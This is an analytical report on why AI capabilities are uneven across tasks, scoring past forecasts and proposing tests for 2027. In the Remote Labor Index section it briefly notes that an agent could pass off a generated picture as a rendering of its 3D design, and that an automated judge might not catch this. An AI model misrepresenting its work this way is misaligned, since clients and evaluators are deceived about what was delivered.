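A strong general factor doesn't rule out jaggedness, because the analysis compares models with each other, not tasks. Suppose three models score 80, 85 and 90 on mathematics and 20, 25 and 30 on reading clocks. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one component accounts for all the variation. Yet every model scores 60 points higher on mathematics, and a component analysis removes that gap at the start by subtracting each test's average score. The variation that the general factor doesn't explain in Epoch AI's analysis is therefore unevenness between models. It can't show why all models do better at some tasks than at others, which is what most of the explanations are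 about.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs every task, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and models improve at many tasks together only because developers pay for progress in each. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had prioritized coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Claude has since become strong in mathematics, which is consistent with both worlds.

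Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 within a category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between categories. The difference should be larger if the type of task greatly affected which models do best.

### Comparisons that hold one predictor steady

Researchers can avoid much of the trouble with correlated predictors by comparing pairs of cases that are similar on one predictor and different on another. The table lists such comparisons from the preceding sections, with rows for the predictor that is about equal and columns for the one that differs.

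| Held about equal | Checking varies | Data varies | Length varies | Developer attention varies | Form of input varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Checking** | – | Same problems: Python 100%, Brainfuck 6.2% | Model with a one-hour horizon: 50% at one hour, 35% at two | Software engineering: Fable 5.1 167, GPT-6 Astra 164 | Inserting words 98.0%, letters 21.2% |
| **Data** | Brainfuck: 6.2% without tools, 36% with them (checks in use only) | – | **Empty** | **Empty** | Olmo 3 after the same further training: tokens 72.9%, bytes 78.6% |
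| **Length** | **Empty** | Gleam and MoonBit: 0–1% before extra training, about 15% after | – | Same software comparison as above | Screen work: horizons 40–100 times shorter than for software |
| **Developer attention** | Working code and elegant code (**not measured**) | **Empty** | **Empty** | – | Same Olmo 3 comparison as above |

None of the matched comparisons is perfect. Brainfuck is awkward as well as rare, and screen work may also have less training data than software. The Gleam and MoonBit scores before and after the extra training come from different models. In the Brainfuck comparison with tools, GPT-5.4 was not allowed to generate its code with Python, but it had unlimited attempts.

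Only the row that holds ease of checking equal is full. Data, length and the form of the input are all associated with large differences in performance even when answers are equally easy to check, so ease of checking can't be the whole explanation. The evidence on developer attention is much weaker, since it consists of a three-point gap between two companies' models.

By contrast, the column in which checking varies has almost no evidence about training. Its only measured result, for Brainfuck, comes from checks during use. Karpathy's observation that models write working code but not elegant code is the right kind of comparison, but it is one programmer's impression. Matched comparisons have therefore tested ease of checking, the best-known explanation, the least. This lack of testing doesn't count against the explanation, because nobody has run the comparison and found no effect.

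Tacit knowledge would add another column with nothing in it, because nobody has isolated its effect from those of data and checking.

### What a decisive study would measure

A decisive study would test AI on a broad sample of tasks and measure each predictor separately, before anyone saw the results. For ease of checking, it would record how long graders take and how often two graders working independently agree. For training data, it would count public examples and note whether they show the work or only the finished product. It would measure length by timing skilled workers, tacit knowledge by seeing how well beginners learn from a written guide, and developers' attention by collecting suppliers' sales figures.

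Prunty and colleagues partly show how to do this. They estimated AI systems' abilities from test results, and separately asked 410 employees in six fields how much each ability matters in their work. Employees know what their own jobs require, even if they may be bad at predicting what AI can do. They could report equally well how they tell good work from bad.

The study would need extra tasks that break the usual pattern, such as checkable tasks with little data and well-recorded tasks that are hard to check. If this lowered the correlation between the two predictors from 0.9 to 0.3, the variance inflation factor would fall from 5.3 to

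1 / (1 − 0.09) = 1.1

Other things equal, 200 such tasks would be as informative as about 960 tasks that follow the usual pattern. The researchers would also have to repeat the tests on several generations of models, because they can't distinguish a high starting level from rapid improvement with a single round.

Researchers could start more easily with existing data. Mertens and colleagues have workers' ratings of AI answers for 6,648 O*NET tasks, and both indices score tasks from the same database. Matching the ratings to the index scores task by task would show whether verification, data abundance or tacit knowledge predicts which answers workers accept.

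Such a test would have to allow for selection effects, which occur when the features being studied influence which tasks are included. Suppose that checkability and plentiful data are unrelated, and that 400 tasks fall into four groups of 100: both, only one, only the other, and neither. If researchers drop the 100 tasks with neither feature because AI seems unsuited to them, the two features have a correlation of −0.5 in the remaining 300, so tasks with one appear less likely to have the other. Mertens and colleagues removed tasks that GPT-4 considered unsuitable, so their data may contain this kind of distortion. Selection also makes simple comparisons between fields misleading. The first version of the RL feasibility index put construction and repair near the bottom, while workers accepted AI's answers in those fields more often than in almost any other. Both results can be right because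 the workers rated only the written parts of those jobs, while the index also includes the physical parts, which it scores as zero. Selection may affect benchmarks too, since Epoch AI suspects that the ones on which leading models do badly attract the most attention.

Even a well-designed survey of tasks would leave open whether easy checks cause progress, since progress may also lead companies to build checks. An experiment could settle this, starting with 100 pairs of tasks that lack a good check but are alike in data, length and commercial value. Researchers would choose one task from each pair by coin toss, have experts write a marking guide for it, and use the guide to train a model with reinforcement learning. For the other task, the experts would spend the same number of hours writing worked examples, and the model would get the same amount of computing power to learn from them. Both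 tasks would receive equal attention, but only one would have a check. If the tasks with checks improved more on new examples, as judged by people who had not seen the guides, that would show that ease of checking has an effect of its own. At the 40 hours per task that FrontierCode needed, the marking guides would take about 4,000 hours of expert work, and the worked examples would take another 4,000.

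## Where the explanations forecast different things

Comparing the explanations' forecasts with what later models can do is an easier way to test them than running a new experiment. Most forecasts are useless for this because nearly all the explanations lead to the same ones, such as that AI will write software before it can repair a boiler.

### What makes a forecast sharp

A sharp forecast names a task, a threshold and a date, and a rival explanation gives the same outcome a clearly different probability. Many prominent forecasts don't meet this standard. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that this can't be scored because the report doesn't define AGI. The LEAP panel of experts and skilled forecasters defines AGI as AI that beats experts in the top tenth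 at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the cost of a person, and the panel's median date for it is 2050.

Forecasters often use the Brier score to grade probabilities. If *p* is the probability that someone gave to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is

(p − o)²

and lower is better.

| Probability given | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
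|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The bold forecaster who says 0.9 does much better than the cautious one when the event happens and much worse when it doesn't. If such events happen with frequency *q*, boldness has the better average when

0.01q + 0.81(1 − q) < 0.16q + 0.36(1 − q)

which works out at *q* > 0.75. So boldness helps only people who have good reason for it.

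The score can separate the explanations only if their forecasts differ enough. If ease of checking implies a 0.90 probability of success and training data implies 0.85, a success gives them scores of 0.01 and 0.02, which are almost the same. If training data implies 0.20 instead, its score is 0.64.

### Erdil's list, two years on

In December 2024, Erdil used Moravec's paradox to predict that mathematics and science, software, art and parts of management would be automated before car repair, plumbing and surgery. Erdil gave no dates or thresholds and wrote of "partially or fully automated" tasks, so only the order can be tested.

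Erdil's four early kinds of work and three later ones make twelve pairs. Mathematics and software are clearly ahead of all three manual trades in late 2026, so six pairs are right. Robots still fail at nearly half of simple chores in unfamiliar homes, and repairing a car is much harder than putting away toys. Art is probably ahead too. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects in *Remote Labor Index*, and the few successes were mostly creative, such as sound effects for a video game, advertisements and logos. But novels, which Erdil also named, have no standard test. The three management pairs can't be scored, because Erdil expected people to keep those jobs for social and legal reasons while AI made them more productive.

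Nine out of twelve is a good record, but it provides little support for the evolutionary argument, because ease of checking and training data would also have predicted that software and mathematics would come before plumbing. Only human difficulty predicts this order poorly, since most people would find it easier to learn plumbing than to prove new theorems. Erdil's distinctive claims were that novels and management belong in the early group even though both are hard to check, but nobody has measured AI's performance on either well.

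Erdil was also right about how research would advance. Erdil saw only one obstacle, a shortage of good data, and proposed paying people for more and having models generate the rest. AI companies have since done both on a large scale. In mathematics, though, this approach also relies on ease of checking.

### Wei's predictions

Wei made more specific predictions in a 2025 talk to the Stanford AI Club. *AI in 2025*, a summary of the talk, reports several of them.

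| Task | Wei's prediction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | AI could automate it by 2027 | Claude led over 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February |
| Software development | Extremely accelerated | Largely right |
| Plumbing and hairdressing | Probably very hard for AI | Right so far |
| Planning a date that pleases Wei's girlfriend | Impossible | A joke, with only one qualified judge |

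The figures for Anthropic come from *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). They show rapid change, but a quarter of the work is far from all of it. Whether Wei is right also depends on what counts as automated and whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of the year.

These predictions don't test verifier's law alone, because Wei used several rules of thumb to make them. In *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, he expected faster progress on tasks that are digital, easy for people or rich in data. AI could still improve quickly at a task with little data if the task had a single clear measure of success, since a model could then generate its own data. AI's success with software supports all of these rules except the one about what people find easy.

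Tasks where the rules conflict are more informative. Competition mathematics is hard for most people but has a clear measure of success, and AI mastered it quickly. Folding a towel is easy for people, but it is a physical task, and robots are still slow at it. The rule that tasks easy for people are easy for AI was wrong in both cases.

Wei's written forecast, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, was bolder. He expected AI to solve any solvable problem with all five of his properties "in the next few years". In mathematics, AI has already gone beyond that. Most of the open problems it solved in 2026 lack the fifth property, a graded score, because a Lean check of a proof gives only a pass or a fail.

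Almost nobody expected this. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of it happening by December 2027. AI solved one in September 2026, so Todd's Brier score was

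(0.07 − 1)² = 0.86

Among the other forecasts, the largest surprises were in the most checkable fields, as Wei's law would suggest. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics questions, Todd expected AI to reach 32% by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. On a test of competitive programming, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, and AI had reached 53% a year before that. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. The comparison is loose, though, because the share of work tasks measures adoption and the other two measure ability.

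### Freelance work that only people can judge

The Remote Labor Index is a harder test of Wei's explanation, because people have to judge the work. Mazeika and colleagues bought 240 finished projects, most from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and produces its own version. Three evaluators compare it with the professional's work and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The index leaves out physical work, teamwork and anything that requires talking to the client.

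| Date | Best agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). On 240 projects, successes rose from 6 to about 99 in thirteen months.

Part of it comes from better tools. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale AI, gave agents more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a separate agent that critiqued the work and sent it back for revision. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety) reports that this loop improved the results.

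**Ease of checking** gave no reason to expect such a steep rise. Evaluating a project took 11.4 minutes on average, far longer than the few seconds Wei requires, and programs do it badly. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match people's verdicts on earlier models. On two newer models, the judge accepted two to three times as many projects as people did. For example, a model could pass off a generated picture as a rendering of its 3D design, and the judge might not open the design to check.

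Even the human verdicts may be noisier than they seem. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. But when almost everything fails, agreement is easy. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree in

0.975² + 0.025² = 95.1%

of cases. The high agreement therefore doesn't show that people would agree about which good projects to accept.

A supporter of Wei could reply that many early failures were easy to check. In 2025, 17.6% of the projects had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete, and a program can catch many of these faults. The AI judge also ranked the models almost correctly, which might be enough to train on. If this defence is right, progress should slow once the remaining faults are matters of quality, which affected 45.6% of the projects in 2025. The defence will be hard to maintain if the score passes 80% by the end of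 2027 without a reliable automatic judge.

The **tacit knowledge** explanation does no better. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking guides, but found that a design could meet every point and still fall below professional standards. If such unwritten standards firmly limited what AI could do, the score should have levelled off early, but it did not.

**Task length** gives a mixed result. METR's curve predicts how often a model with a given time horizon should complete a project of the median length, 11.5 hours:

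| Model | Time horizon | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 20% | 1.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours | 75% | about 21% |

The predicted success rates are far too high, but the predicted improvement between the two models is close to the actual one. The log-odds of success were predicted to rise by 2.5 and rose by 2.7. Project length itself can't explain this match, because the Center for AI Safety found that success doesn't fall as projects get longer. Agents fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing a recorded tune, and finish in minutes some artwork that takes a person hours. Time horizons probably track this progress because they also reflect general ability.

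**Training data and developer attention** both fit the rise, since companies have spent heavily on professionals' work. But no one published a forecast of it based on either explanation, and outsiders don't know how much of the spending went to architecture or animation.

Erdil's forecast came closest. In March 2025, seven months before the index appeared, Erdil wrote that AI would do very badly on any good test of remote work, and that a straight-line projection might put success decades away but would be wrong. The scores followed this pattern. In the first six months the score rose 1.7 points. At that rate, AI would have needed another 29 years to reach 100%. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* reported in mid-2026 that the score had "barely moved", but within months it was ten times higher.

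Erdil's reasoning was general, however, and named no score. The forecasting site Manifold did attach probabilities. In early 2026 its traders gave a 33% chance that the best score would be at least 40% by the end of the year, according to *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* (Manifold). If the official leaderboard confirms Fable 5.2's result, their Brier score on that question will be

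(0.33 − 1)² = 0.45

which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50%.

### Six tests for the end of 2027

Better tests would use tasks for which the explanations lead to different forecasts, such as jobs that exposure indices rate differently. The tasks on which Wei expects slow progress include translation into languages with little text, and Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification* gives Tlingit, an indigenous language of Alaska and western Canada, as an example. The forecasts below are inferences from the simplest version of each explanation, and its supporters might not accept them. The deadline for every test is 31 December 2027.

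| Task | What counts as a pass | Expect a pass (a failure counts against them) | Expect a failure (a pass counts against them) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-plant monitoring | AI handles 200 unfamiliar faults in a training simulator at least as well as licensed operators | Ease of checking, task length, tacit knowledge, evolutionary age | Training data, developer attention, human difficulty |
| Household manipulation | A robot succeeds at 80% of ten new chores in unfamiliar homes, in at most twice a person's time | Training data, task length, developer attention, human difficulty | Ease of checking, tacit knowledge, evolutionary age |
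| Translation into Tlingit | Fluent readers rate at least half of 200 passages as good as a professional's | Task length, evolutionary age | Ease of checking, training data, tacit knowledge, developer attention, human difficulty |
| Long fiction | Editors who don't know the author accept AI novels as often as those of published novelists | Training data, evolutionary age | Ease of checking, task length, tacit knowledge, developer attention, human difficulty |
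| Laboratory biology | AI directs a technician and settles 50 unpublished questions as well as experienced biologists, with two weeks for each | Task length, developer attention, evolutionary age | Ease of checking, training data, tacit knowledge, human difficulty |
| Running a business | AI runs 20 online shops for six months and makes at least the median profit of human owners | Developer attention, evolutionary age | Ease of checking, training data, task length, tacit knowledge, human difficulty |

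Power-plant monitoring separates ease of checking from training data most clearly. A simulator can score thousands of attempts, so the ease-of-checking explanation predicts that AI will do well. But plants keep their records private and few customers would pay for the skill, so the training-data explanation predicts that it will do badly. The tacit-knowledge explanation also predicts that AI will do well, because operators work largely from written procedures.

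Long fiction is the reverse case. Training data includes a vast number of novels, but judging a new one takes an editor days and depends on taste. If models failed at long fiction, difficulty of checking would still not be the only possible explanation. One view raised in Patel's June 2026 interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes educational videos about mathematics, is that good writing requires an understanding of other minds that AI lacks. However, Prunty and colleagues found that understanding other people was among the models' strongest abilities.

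The forecasts from task length assume that time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. From about 40 hours in November 2026, they would reach

40 × 2^(13/3.6) = about 490 hours

by the deadline. That covers a two-week experiment, but a novel or six months in charge of a shop takes more like 1,000 hours. With a deadline at the end of 2028, the same trend would reach nearly 5,000 hours and the explanation would expect a pass on all six tests. The date is therefore as important as the task.

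AI's performance on household manipulation is the most likely to change soon. Figure is collecting millions of hours of recordings, and Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 made substantial progress on robotics tests. Success at household manipulation would count against the evolutionary argument, which predicts that AI will master dexterity last.

Suppose that each explanation gives 0.8 to every pass it expects and 0.2 to the others. A correct call then scores 0.04 and a wrong one 0.64, so the average over six tests is

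0.04 + 0.1 × (number of wrong calls)

An explanation must get at least four of the six results right to beat the score of 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. Guessing by coin toss would do that 34% of the time, so six results could seriously weaken the case for an explanation but couldn't establish it.

Ease of checking and tacit knowledge lead to the same forecast on all six tests. Telling the two explanations apart would require testing a skill that a program can score but people can't explain, such as the reflexes used in a fast video game. Erdil has made a forecast about those reflexes.

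### Patel and Erdil in November 2026

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records Erdil's predictions for the end of 2027. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, expects AI to beat any game on Steam (a large online shop for video games) and to control robots that do simple chores such as folding laundry at roughly human speed.

Both predictions name a task and a date, and a single game that AI can't beat would refute the one about games. Ease of checking should help AI succeed at games, because most of them keep score and a computer can run many copies at once. Laundry is a more surprising choice from someone who used Moravec's paradox to argue that manual trades would be automated late, although folding a shirt takes much less skill than surgery. For the laundry prediction to come true, robots would have to fold several times faster than Figure's did in September.

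Patel and Erdil disagree more about the long run. On 13 November Patel wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said this was most of a decade away. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

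Patel's forecast is based on ease of checking. AI solved hard mathematics problems because they were well defined and their answers could be checked, and Patel thinks much of AI research is similar. A company wants to know whether a new training method works and cares less about why. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities, and thinks AI research needs them even less than mathematics does.

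The forecast then also depends on progress in this one field spreading to all the others. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel says that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, and he doesn't think they could do every office job even if companies were willing to use them. On his account, automated researchers would make a decade or so of ordinary progress in a short time, and AI would then become good at work that is hard to check today, so its jaggedness would be temporary.

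Erdil doubts that better software alone can do this. With a fixed amount of computing power and little new data from the real world, Erdil expects the gains to run out sooner and puts the chance of a long, self-sustaining acceleration over the next three years at 10–20%. This fits what Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu said earlier in the 2025 podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which required changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. If each field needs its own data, equipment or organisation, success in checkable fields won't quickly carry over to the rest.

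AI research may also be harder to check than Patel suggests. A program can quickly test whether a new method improves a small model, but finding out whether it improves the largest models can take a training run that costs many millions of dollars. Such a test doesn't meet Wei's conditions of speed and scalability.

Their forecasts can't be scored against each other directly, because Patel gives no probability and the two use different dates. Erdil's forecast is easier to compare with that of Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated him and puts the chance of the same explosion before 2029 above 50%. If we treat Kokotajlo's figure as 50%, he would score 0.25 whether or not it happens, while Erdil would score 0.04 if it doesn't and 0.64 if it does. Kokotajlo has been too early before, though by less than many expected. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable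 progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

Transfer between fields would be an earlier sign than an explosion. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested this test in a debate with Narayanan, Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* If AI research speeds up greatly in 2027 and models also improve at laboratory biology and running a business, without much new data from either, that would support Patel's assumption. A speedup only in mathematics, code and AI research would support Erdil's.

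### Narayanan's case against forecasting

Narayanan thinks society can do without forecasts like these. AI researchers have a poor record of predicting what AI will be able to do. Even a breakthrough takes a long time to change how people live and work. Factories took about 40 years to replace steam with electric power. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* also cites Waymo, which began testing cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. Policymakers could have used that time to plan for drivers who would lose work, but they are only now reacting. He would put the effort into adapting to technology that already exists.

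Freelance work gives this view some support. The index score rose sixteenfold in about a year, but OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, describes a shift in the kinds of work clients want, with larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. This change is much milder than the scores alone might suggest, although both companies profit from such projects.

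The argument that technology spreads slowly enough to leave time to react is weaker where the developer is also the user. Anthropic could give Claude a leading role in a quarter of its research and development within six months because it needed no new factories, permits or customers. If Patel is right about AI research, there would not be much time to react. People who must commit years ahead, such as a student choosing between accountancy and plumbing, can't wait for the technology to arrive either.

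In the debate with Cotra, Narayanan objected to narrow yes-or-no questions and preferred to test whole worldviews against many indicators, with people judging how well each worldview fits. That approach can cover claims that no single question captures, such as whether the outside world limits the speed of AI progress. But it lets each side interpret the results in its own favour, unless both agree beforehand which results would count against them.
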